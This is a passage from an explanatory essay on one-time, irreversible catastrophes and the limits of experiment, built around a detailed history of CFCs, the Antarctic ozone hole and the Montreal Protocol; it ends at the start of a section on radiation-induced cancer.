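# Catastrophes that cannot be tested in advance: irreversible, one-time harms and the limits of experiment

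## Why some catastrophes cannot be tested in advance

Some technologies could cause unprecedented and irreversible harm to the whole planet. People usually make a new technology safer by trying it on a small scale, seeing what goes wrong and changing the design. This worked for bridges, drugs and aircraft because even a terrible failure left most people alive and able to build the next one differently. The method fails for a *one-time catastrophe*, a harm so large or lasting that society cannot learn from it and try again. Ozone depletion, cancers from radiation exposure and the possible harms of advanced AI all raise this problem, though to different degrees. Researchers have written about it since at least the 1950s.

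### The argument

A *controlled experiment* changes one thing, compares the result with an untreated case, can be repeated and keeps its effects contained. Containment is easy to overlook because it takes no special effort in most laboratories. In *Society as a laboratory*, the sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) consider an experiment contained if the experimenters can reverse or interrupt what they do, or if its effects outside the laboratory are too small to matter. On their account, society forgives scientists their failed experiments because the failures are contained in this way.

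The argument then has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A controlled experiment needs comparison, repetition and containment.
2. Some harms would appear only once a technology is in use at full scale.
3. For these harms full scale means the whole Earth, and there is no untreated Earth for comparison and no spare one for a second trial.
4. The harm may follow the exposure by decades, or strike so seldom that a long run of safe trials proves little.
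5. Once the harm has happened, nobody can undo it within the time that matters to those affected.
6. So no controlled experiment can reproduce such a harm at full scale, and the first full test is the use of the technology in the world.

The argument depends most on premise 2, a factual claim that needs checking case by case. If a small test contains the whole mechanism of the harm, the conclusion does not follow. A chemist, for example, may learn most of what matters from a reaction in a flask. The conclusion rules out only the assurance that comes from having run the whole process before and seen it end well. It does not imply that the harm is likely, or that nobody can know anything about it beforehand.

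### Four obstacles

The premises combine four obstacles: the lack of a second Earth, irreversibility, latency and rarity. They are worth separating because money and patience help with only some of them.

Whatever their budget, researchers have no second Earth to use for comparison. They can compare the planet with its own past, but many other things change over the same period. They can run simulations, but these contain only the processes that somebody thought to include. Or they can look for a *natural experiment*, an unplanned event, such as a volcanic eruption, that resembles the test they cannot run. Krohn and Weyer give an example from the study of nuclear war. In 1982 John Birks and Paul Crutzen proposed that smoke from burning cities and forests would cool the planet drastically. Five years later a thunderstorm set fire to about 200 square kilometres of forest on the border of California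 and Oregon, and meteorologists found temperatures some 20°C lower there than in unaffected areas. The fire covered about 0.1 percent of the area that a world war might burn. It is decent evidence that smoke cools the ground beneath it, but it does not show whether the smoke of a thousand such fires would spread around the globe and stay aloft, as a worldwide winter would require.

A claim that harm is irreversible always needs to specify a time period. A pollutant that leaves the air after sixty years does irreversible harm to a fifty-year-old, but perhaps not to a country. Some damage heals by itself over time, and money can help repair other damage if a clean-up method exists, but neither time nor money can reverse extinction. A planet-wide clean-up would also itself be a technology that nobody has tried at full scale.

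*Latency*, the time between exposure to a hazard and the harm it causes, can be overcome by waiting, but only if exposure stays small in the meantime. Spending more to enroll ten times as many subjects makes a study more precise, but it does not make a cancer that takes thirty years appear any sooner. Use of a substance rarely stays constant while researchers wait. Suppose that use doubles every five years and that the harm takes twenty years to show. When the first victims fall ill, use is sixteen times what it was when they were exposed, and most of the resulting illness is still to come. Something similar happened with the insecticide DDT. In 1948, early in its use, the American Medical Association warned that its chronic effects were "entirely unexplored". Farmers used it anyway, and researchers gradually learned from that use that DDT builds up in fat tissue and passes from mothers to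 newborn children.

### Rarity and the rule of three

The failure rate that testing can rule out depends on the number of trials. If trials are independent and each has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate consistent with no failures at the usual 95 percent level. Taking logarithms then gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

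A hundred trials without failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 percent, and eighty safe years cannot rule out a yearly risk of almost 4 percent. The true risk may be lower, but the record alone is not enough to show it. Showing from the record alone that a yearly risk is below one in a million would take about three million safe years, roughly ten times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

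Money can help by paying for many trials at once. If 400 reactors run for fifty years without a major accident, that makes 20,000 reactor-years, and the upper bound on the risk falls to 0.015 percent per reactor per year. But if a single accident anywhere would be a catastrophe for everyone, the combined risk from all 400 reactors matters. The upper bound on that risk is 400 times as high, or 6 percent a year, the same as after fifty safe years with one reactor. Engineers who add copies therefore learn more about each copy but nothing more about the safety of the world, unless they can run the copies somewhere a failure would stay contained, which premise 2 rules out.

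The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same from year to year. When a technology spreads or grows more powerful, its early safe years were trials of a milder version, so the rule gives them too much weight.

The remaining option is to estimate the probability from theory. Physicists or engineers who understand a mechanism well enough can justify a very low figure without waiting millions of years. But even if the arithmetic is correct, the calculation covers only the causes they list. Clifford Beck, a senior official of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in a 1965 internal memorandum that no objective method of calculating the probability of reactor accidents existed even in principle, because the analyst must first choose which conditions to assume. The American reactor safety study of 1974 did not include cable fires among the events that might start a major accident. In 1975,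 a candle that someone was using to look for leaks started a serious cable fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. Krohn and Weyer report that later tests, which took candles into account, found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors.

### How the idea developed

The description of ordinary industrial activity as an experiment on the Earth goes back at least to *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean* (1957), in which the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess treated the burning of fossil fuel as a large-scale geophysical experiment. They did not mean this as an alarm. They wrote that the increase in carbon dioxide was still small, though it might become significant if fuel use kept rising exponentially, and that the existing data were too poor to measure future changes accurately. They expected a total rise of 20 to 40 percent, which they thought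 would be enough to show what effects, if any, it had on weather and climate. Time magazine's *One Big Greenhouse*, published before the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, described Revelle as not yet at the stage of warning, but intent on watching and recording. Scientists could observe the experiment, but they had no untreated case for comparison and no means of stopping it.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the problem of stopping a technology central to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His account of the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). One response is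 the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm. Collingridge instead preferred decisions that remain easy to correct, which meant keeping several technical options open, building many small units rather than a few very large ones, and choosing designs that tolerate error. Genus and Stirling add that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may apply to a whole class of similar decisions. For example, a regulator assessing a new long-lived chemical can draw on how earlier ones behaved.

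*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to three assumptions, about time, knowledge and the power of the actors involved. The assumption about time matters most for one-time catastrophes. In Collingridge's late phase, changing course is expensive and frustrating, but society still exists, has noticed the harm and can pay to change course. Without that phase, his remedies lose much of their point, since they all limit the damage from mistakes and make them easier to correct.

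Krohn and Weyer moved the argument from control to knowledge. They argue that engineers and firms present a new technology as the application of proven knowledge, when introducing it is often the only real test of that knowledge. Releasing genetically manipulated bacteria, for instance, is the only way to settle finally whether they harm the environment. Safety theory is especially hard to test because it makes predictions about accidents, and the accidents that would confirm or refute it are the ones it is meant to prevent. Aviation can manage this problem because crashes are rare and bounded, and investigators study each one to make the next aircraft a little better.

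The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that we cannot rely on trial and error for the worst class of harms. He called a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. Human attitudes to danger, he observed, formed through repeated disasters such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents. An existential disaster leaves nobody to learn from it, so waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage cannot work. He argued instead for foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before anyone has seen the harm.

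Bostrom placed the thinning of the ozone layer among risks that are global but endurable, rather than in this class. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that his threshold is needlessly high, since it excludes mass suffering across the planet if humanity survives. The objection is a good one as far as testing is concerned, because trial and error also fails for survivable harms when everyone is exposed before anyone detects the harm and repair takes generations.

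### Whether use in society counts as an experiment

The comparison of society to a laboratory has an obvious weakness, because nobody controls the experiment. In the natural and social sciences, an experimenter stands outside the system under study, decides what it consists of, sets the conditions and can stop the experiment. Nobody is in that position with an electricity supply. It consists of cables and turbines, but also of laws, billing arrangements and operators, and it works only if all of these fit together. The operators may go on strike, or depart from a protocol because they think following it would be wrong. Companies and public agencies alter parts of the system from within, for their own purposes. If engineers also keep redesigning the technology while people use it, it becomes unclear which system the results are about. The objection is that introducing a technology is not an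 experiment in the scientific sense, and that moral rules made for experiments, such as requiring the subjects' consent, do not apply to it merely because it is called an experiment.

Krohn and Weyer had partly guarded against this. They reserve the word for cases with hypotheses, arrangements for observing the effects and an organised research process. Where there is no organised research process, they prefer to speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes". The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, concedes more, accepting that these experiments have no clearly distinguishable experimenter and that society learns from them by trial and error, not by testing hypotheses. He considers a technology experimental if there is little operating experience with it, whatever anyone calls it, and thinks the useful question is what would make its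 introduction acceptable. He argues against requiring individual consent, because it would give every affected person a veto over a collective risk and because the information needed for consent often does not exist yet. Instead, he derives sixteen conditions from the principles of medical ethics.

| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable social experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits; monitoring, with respect for privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks as far as reasonably possible; deliberate scaling up; flexibility and no lock-in; no loss of resilience |
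| Doing good | Reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear division of responsibilities |
| Respect for autonomy | Subjects have information; democratically legitimate bodies approve; subjects can influence the experiment; subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | Protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people; fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

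This answers the objection reasonably well for most technologies. If nobody is in control by default, the conditions describe how much control people would have to build and who should be responsible for it. For a one-time catastrophe, several of the conditions cannot be met. People cannot withdraw from an experiment on the atmosphere, and compensation requires survivors with something to give. Van de Poel calls his conditions prima facie obligations, which weightier reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. Failing to meet some of them therefore does not automatically forbid a technology, but it does remove most of what made the experiment tolerable.

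Van de Poel and Bostrom disagree about whether to introduce technologies gradually and watch for harm. Van de Poel, following Collingridge and Karl Popper, favours this approach because he distrusts anticipation. He thinks surprises will come regardless and that attempts at foresight drift towards thrilling but improbable scenarios, such as the "grey goo" of self-replicating nanorobots that consume all the matter on the planet. Bostrom thinks that by the time watching reveals the harm, it is too late. For each technology, the better approach depends on whether limited use would reveal the harm of widespread use. If harm grows steadily with use and shows up quickly, *staged release*, which widens use in steps with a decision at each to continue or stop, will catch it. But if harm appears only past a threshold or after a long delay, every early stage can look safe.

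### Five dates for each case

To make the cases comparable, each of them reports five dates, as far as they exist.

- **First use:** when people began to use the technology, or release the substance, outside contained research.
- **First warning:** when someone first published a reasoned case that this particular harm could happen.
- **First detected harm:** when someone first measured the harm and traced it to its cause.
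- **First binding rule:** when a law or treaty first obliged users or producers to limit the hazard.
- **Expected recovery:** when researchers expect the harm to have ended, if they expect it to end at all.

The gaps between the dates matter more than the dates. The *detection lag* is the time from the start of a harm to its recognition, and researchers can often date that start only afterwards. The *recovery lag* is the time from the end of the cause to the end of the harm. For a technology that nobody has used yet, researchers can date only a warning and perhaps a rule.

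The order of events also varies, and a warning can come late or achieve nothing. Herbicides and wood preservatives contaminated with dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product of manufacture, came onto the market around 1950. Factory workers had already developed severe skin disease in 1949. The German producer Boehringer changed its process and in 1957 wrote to manufacturers worldwide about the danger and the remedy. According to Krohn and Weyer, the letter was "filed and forgotten" at the American company Dow. Production by the old method grew, and Agent Orange, a mixture containing one of these herbicides, was used as a weapon in the Vietnam War from 1961 to 1970.

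## CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. From the 1930s, manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. CFCs destroy ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up. Ozone there absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer. By the time anyone measured the damage, people had been using CFCs for half a century and the gases had spread through the whole atmosphere. Governments phased them out before the worst harm occurred, and researchers expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state within this century.

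### A refrigerant that passed its tests

In the 1920s household refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, and leaks killed people in their homes. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, wanted a non-toxic, non-flammable replacement, and in 1928 his team settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12. They exposed guinea pigs to it and the animals survived. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley breathed in the vapour and blew out a candle with it to show that the gas was neither toxic nor flammable.

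These tests were sensible and their results were correct. CFCs are nearly harmless to a person in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing near the ground removes them from the air, but a toxicologist in 1930 had no reason to ask where the gas would be half a century later. CFC-11, the other early product, lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere, and CFC-12 lasts about a hundred.

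Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, report that CFC production grew by 12 to 17 percent a year up to 1974, doubling every four to six years. Any harm that took many years to appear would therefore show only after use had multiplied.

The British chemist James Lovelock was the first to find CFCs far from any source. He had invented a detector that could measure them at a few parts per trillion, and on a voyage to Antarctica and back in 1971 and 1972 he found CFC-11 in the air throughout. Writing in *Nature* in 1973, he and two colleagues judged that these compounds posed "no conceivable hazard" and suggested using them to trace the movement of air and sea water. They were right about toxicity, since breathing fifty parts per trillion of an inert gas is harmless. But the amount he found roughly matched all that industry had ever released, so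 hardly any of it was breaking down.

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. He and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, considered the processes that remove pollutants from the lower atmosphere. CFCs do not dissolve in rain, react with hydroxyl, the radical that breaks down most pollutants, or absorb the wavelengths of sunlight that reach the lower atmosphere. They would instead mix slowly upwards into the stratosphere, where higher-energy ultraviolet light would split the molecules and release chlorine. Molina and Rowland published this conclusion in *Nature* in June 1974 and warned that the chlorine would destroy ozone.

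### The chlorine cycle

Their argument rests on two reactions, which begin once ultraviolet light has knocked a chlorine atom (Cl) off a CFC molecule.

1. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
2. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is left unchanged and can repeat the steps, so it acts as a catalyst. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it sinks back into the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out.

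Chlorine stops destroying ozone for a time when chlorine atoms react with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), or when chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Neither compound destroys ozone. Chemists call them reservoirs because they hold most of the chlorine at any moment.

The second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only high in the stratosphere. Lower down, where most of the ozone is, the reservoirs hold the chlorine in inactive forms. The models therefore predicted the first clear loss near 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that scientists expected the global average amount of ozone overhead to fall by only about 1 percent per decade. Ozone varies so much naturally, and instruments drift so much, that nobody expected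 to detect such a change for a decade or longer.

Forecasts of the eventual ozone loss rose and fell as laboratories revised the reaction rates. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7 percent in 1976, more than 16 percent in 1979 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. Newman and colleagues cite another 1979 forecast, of 15 to 18 percent if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere. Some governments acted on the early figures. Oregon banned CFC aerosol sprays from 1977 and the US federal government banned most of them in 1978. But CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents remained unrestricted, and world production was growing again by the mid-1980s, when the official estimate of the loss was the lowest it had ever been.

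### The hole over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley, its station on the Antarctic coast, since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. The instrument compares ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with ones it absorbs weakly. Readings are in Dobson units. One unit equals a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick at sea-level pressure, so a normal reading of 300 units equals a layer 3 millimetres thick.

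In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* that October ozone over Halley had fallen from about 300 units to around 200. The loss, about a third of the ozone column, occurred only in September and October, the southern spring. They plotted it against the rise of CFCs and suggested that chlorine was destroying ozone in the extreme cold of the polar vortex, the ring of wind that encloses the Antarctic stratosphere in winter. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, the lowest satellite reading of the year fell from 194 units in 1979 to 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985, and reached a record low of 73 in 1994.

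NASA's scientists noticed the low ozone readings before the British paper appeared, according to Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data. Their account contradicts the popular story that NASA missed the hole because its software had thrown the readings away as errors. The software inferred total ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ranged from 200 to 650 units. It marked readings far outside that range as unreliable but kept them. Processing ran about nine months late, so the team did not see the October 1983 data until June 1984. They noticed the mass of marked readings within hours, ruled out a faulty satellite and looked for a ground measurement to check against. The only one available, from the American station at the South Pole, was normal and about twice as high as the satellite values.

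The South Pole reading was wrong. According to Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017), the operator had used the wrong channels on the instrument. Schmidt dates the processing to August 1984 but otherwise gives much the same account. Correct readings arrived that October and matched the satellite data. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, but the British paper came out before the conference.

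Bhartia and McPeters have a reputation to defend, and Farman remembered events differently. In a British Library interview, quoted by a reader beneath Gavin Schmidt's article, he complained that NASA had marked some 70 percent of the October data while nobody was looking at it. The dates favour NASA's version, since the team wrote its conference summary five months before Farman's paper appeared. Farman also acknowledged in the interview that NASA had known before then.

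Poor communication caused most of the delay. Halley did not send its readings to the international data centre in Canada, where the NASA team would have looked for them. Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values. The letter went to staff who worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone passed it on to the satellite group. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from Syowa station at a 1984 conference, but few people noticed them. So many groups were measuring ozone that another would soon have published the loss if Farman had not.

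The forecasts also undermined confidence in the satellite's ultraviolet instruments. When the instruments began to degrade soon after launch, an international panel judged them unfit to monitor the ozone layer because the models predicted such small changes, though the instruments could still detect a loss of one third.

### The chemistry that the models lacked

In 1985 chlorine was only one proposed cause of the Antarctic ozone loss. Some scientists thought changed winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below into the stratosphere. Others blamed the solar cycle. Farman objected that five years of weather data from Halley showed no shift in winds or temperatures. The chlorine explanation also had a serious gap, because most of the missing ozone had been below about 20 kilometres, where there are too few free oxygen atoms for the second reaction of the chlorine cycle.

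In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that polar stratospheric clouds, thin clouds of ice and frozen nitric acid that form below about −78°C, explained the Antarctic ozone loss. The sequence below also includes a reaction that other chemists worked out over the next year.

1. In the dark of winter the vortex isolates the Antarctic air, which cools until the clouds form.
2. On the surface of the cloud particles the two reservoirs react with each other: ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The chlorine gas escapes and the nitric acid stays in the particles.
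3. Larger particles sink and carry the nitrogen away, so little nitrogen dioxide remains to lock the chlorine up again.
4. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone and become chlorine monoxide.
5. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join to form Cl₂O₂, and sunlight breaks this up into two chlorine atoms and ordinary oxygen. No free oxygen atoms are needed, and the net result is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂.
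6. In late spring the vortex breaks up, and air rich in ozone flows in from outside.

The fifth step needs two molecules of chlorine monoxide, so its speed rises with the square of their concentration, and doubling the chlorine monoxide destroys ozone four times as fast. This helps explain why chlorine could build up for decades without visible effect and then open a hole within a few years. The Arctic vortex is warmer and less stable than the Antarctic one, so ozone losses there are usually smaller.

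Modellers had left out the reaction between the two reservoirs because it is extremely slow when both are gases. Nobody knew it was worth testing on ice until the ozone hole had been seen. Once chemists had that reason to try it, they measured it in the laboratory within about a year and found it fast. The decisive experiment for this part of the problem was small, cheap and fully contained, and could be done without a second Earth to test on.

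### The aircraft campaign and the Montreal Protocol

The rival explanations led to different predictions about the air inside the vortex. If the winds were responsible, that air should be rising and rich in gases from below. If the sun was responsible, it should contain unusual amounts of nitrogen oxides. If chlorine was responsible, it should contain unusual amounts of chlorine monoxide. In August and September 1987 an American-led expedition, the Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment, flew two research aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile to test these predictions. One, a converted spy plane, entered the vortex at about 18 kilometres.

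The aircraft's instruments found chlorine monoxide at hundreds of times the normal level, low levels of nitrogen oxides and no sign of rising air. In late August 1987, ozone was about the same on both sides of the vortex edge. By mid-September, it fell steeply wherever chlorine monoxide rose, so closely that the two curves looked like mirror images. The best-known of these flights was on 16 September.

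On the same day, in Montreal, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. The expedition announced its preliminary findings two weeks later and published the full analysis in 1989, so governments committed themselves after the hole had appeared but before anyone had established its cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote afterwards that the delegates had deliberately kept the unexplained hole out of the talks and relied on the general theory. Bhartia and McPeters agree that the hole "arguably" had no direct influence on the signing, though they are sure that it later made the public and politicians more willing to accept the phase-out. The delegates had almost certainly seen the pictures of the hole, which the *New York Times* had printed in November 1985, but the text they agreed was moderate. It required industrial countries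 to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and under that rule alone chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising.

The treaty worked because its members could change it quickly. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, but tightening the limits on a substance already listed requires only an *adjustment*. If members cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, they can pass it with a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries. The new limit then binds every member six months after formal notice, without ratification. Members also get new findings from a scientific assessment, which the treaty requires at least every four years. In 1990 they decided to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had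 until 2010 and received money for the change from a common fund.

This comes close to what Collingridge had asked for, a decision that remains easy to correct. But the corrections only made the rules stricter, and they depended on industry finding substitutes.

### The world avoided

Newman and colleagues asked what would have happened without the 1974 warning or any regulation. They used a model of the atmosphere in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another, and assumed that production of CFCs and related gases grew by 3 percent a year from 1974, far below the earlier rate. In their simulation, the world has lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The polar losses last all year. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

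The result for the tropics is the most relevant to testing. Ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere stays constant until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years. Changes in circulation gradually cool the tropical air until the reactions known from the Antarctic begin there too. A monitoring station measuring ozone in that layer would have recorded nearly eighty years without change before the collapse.

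This simulation assumes inaction, although somebody would surely have noticed and acted before two thirds of the ozone was gone. The model also prescribes sea temperatures, so the oceans do not respond to the warming that the extra CFCs would cause. In tests against observations, it made the Antarctic vortex too cold and too long-lived, which favours ozone loss. However, a simpler model with different physics gave similar numbers. An earlier study that assumed growth of around 7 percent a year had chlorine reaching 9 parts per billion in 2002, whereas in the 3 percent case the upper stratosphere reaches that level only in about 2019. The exact percentages matter less than the fact that the largest losses come decades after the emissions that make them hard to avoid.

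### If the refrigerant had contained bromine

The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine would have been worse than chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone in the same way, but sunlight soon breaks up its reservoir compounds, so it stays active at all latitudes and in all seasons, even without polar clouds. Crutzen considered it almost a hundred times as destructive as chlorine, atom for atom, while Newman and colleagues use a factor of 60. At a factor of 60, 0.15 parts per billion of bromine would do as much damage as 9 parts per billion of chlorine.

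Crutzen argued that if industry had used bromine compounds in its refrigerators, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists had the knowledge or instruments to identify the cause. Since nobody had thought about chlorine or bromine in the stratosphere before 1974, he concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky".

Luck may not be the whole explanation. Bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, and the closest bromine equivalent of CFC-12 lasts only two or three years because ordinary sunlight breaks it apart lower in the atmosphere. The scenario therefore requires a longer-lasting bromine compound, such as Halon 1301, a fire-extinguisher gas that lasts about seventy years. The important part of Crutzen's argument still holds, because the engineers preferred chlorine for commercial and technical reasons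 and knew nothing of the ozone chemistry. Midgley's tests with the guinea pigs and the candle could not have shown how the two options differed in their effect on ozone.

### How much the theory achieved

Theorists working from laboratory reaction rates and pencil calculations identified the right substance and the right kind of damage eleven years before anyone reported the damage. Their work led to the first bans, regular scientific assessments and, in March 1985, the Vienna Convention, a treaty that set no limits of its own but to which the Montreal Protocol was later attached. Without that work, the scientists at Halley would have had no suspected cause for the loss they found, and two years would hardly have been enough to identify one.

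The same theorists were wrong about where, at what height and in what season the loss would appear. They also underestimated its size, and their estimates had been shrinking. A government that had waited in 1984 for the models to settle would have concluded that the problem was minor. A small team discovered the loss by repeating a routine measurement that had begun long before anyone suspected CFCs.

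The chemistry missing from the models also made the damage easier to detect. If ozone had declined evenly by 1 percent per decade, as the models predicted, the instruments of the 1980s could hardly have distinguished the change from noise. Reactions on the clouds concentrated the damage over Antarctica, which is nearly uninhabited, for a few months of the year, and made it unmistakable while global losses were still small. People have more time to respond when a hazard's worst effects begin in an empty region and then spread, but nothing guarantees that other hazards will develop that way.

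### Recovery

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) article *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the projections from the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, which WMO publishes with the UN Environment Programme. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, measured against the level before the hole.

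The ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. MeteoWeb's *Il buco nell'ozono del 2026 è tra i più grandi del decennio* (2026), citing the US agencies NOAA and NASA, reports that it averaged about 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October and reached 27.1 million on 18 September. It ranks seventh by average area in 48 years of monitoring, though it was shallower than other large holes. Chlorine levels change by only a percent or two from one year to the next, so they cannot explain the difference between 2025 and 2026.

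Weather can also affect the size of the ozone hole. Large-scale waves normally rise from the lower atmosphere and disturb the polar vortex, but in August and September 2026 they were unusually weak. The vortex stayed wide and cold, so more air reached the conditions in which the cloud reactions occur. Paul Newman, who led the world-avoided study, estimated that the same weather with the chlorine levels of 2000 would have produced a hole 3.5 million square kilometres larger. He also sees the hole's later formation in recent years as a sign of healing, although depletion began relatively early in 2025.

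A more serious doubt concerns chemicals that the treaty does not restrict. Factories still use ozone-depleting substances as *feedstocks*, raw materials for making other products. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues explain that the treaty exempts feedstocks on the assumption that only 0.5 percent of the amount produced escapes. They conclude that continuing emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. According to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026), the delay is seven years, from 2066 to 2073, and the supply chains for electric-car batteries are among the growing sources.

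Earlier forecasts had also slipped. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that the 2006 assessment projected that the combined chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would return to its pre-1980 level in 2049, and that the 2022 assessment moved the date back seventeen years, to 2066.

Such slippage can be detected only if someone measures the air independently of what countries report. In 2018 researchers found that CFC-11 was declining too slowly for a substance supposedly out of production. A year later, measurements at stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the excess came from eastern China. The emissions then dropped. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in Kigali in November 2026 the parties agreed on 695 million dollars for the common fund for 2027 to 2029, but could not agree on how to run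 new monitoring stations in regions that have few. The treaty has now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

WMO and the UN Environment Programme have issued the executive summary of their 2026 ozone assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The assessment also covers how ozone would be affected by particles that people might inject into the stratosphere. In autumn 2026, American government scientists expected the Antarctic ozone hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

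### The five dates

The ozone hole began to open in the late 1970s and was detected within five to ten years. Recovery will take much longer. Industrial countries stopped making CFCs for most uses in 1996, and developing countries did so in 2010. If the 2022 projection holds, Antarctic ozone will recover in about 2066, 70 years after the first of those dates and 56 years after the second.

| Event | Date |
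|---|---|
| First use | Early 1930s |
| First warning | 1974 |
| First detected harm | 1985, with the cause established in 1987 |
| First binding rule | 1977 in Oregon and 1978 in the United States, for aerosol sprays; 1987 by treaty, in force from 1989 |
| Expected recovery | About 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic, or some years later if feedstock emissions continue |

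## Ionizing radiation and cancers that appear decades later

Ionizing radiation carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. It includes X-rays, the gamma rays from a nuclear explosion and the particles that radium gives off. A large dose makes people ill within hours or weeks. A smaller dose raises their chance of developing cancer, which usually appears many years later. Doctors cannot tell such a cancer from one with another cause, so researchers can detect the effect only as an excess of cases in the statistics. To find that excess, they need to know how many cancers there would have been without the radiation.

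Scientists use grays to measure the energy that tissue absorbs from radiation, and sieverts to account for the greater harm that some kinds of radiation do. For X-rays and gamma rays, the two numbers are the same. American regulators use the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert. Mario Schillaci, in Los Alamos Science (1995), gives the world-average dose from natural sources as 238 millirem a year, or about 2.4 millisieverts (mSv).

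### From damaged DNA to a tumour

A high dose of radiation kills so many cells that organs stop working properly. Typical results are skin burns and a fall in blood cells, which occur only above a threshold dose and usually appear soon after exposure.

Radiation can cause cancer in cells that survive it. It breaks a cell's DNA, either directly or by splitting water molecules into reactive fragments. The cell repairs most breaks correctly, but a faulty repair leaves a mutation, which the cell passes on when it divides. Its descendants usually need several more mutations before they grow out of control, which takes time. Schillaci gives the delay as several years for leukaemia and decades for solid tumours. A higher dose makes cancer more likely, but not more severe.

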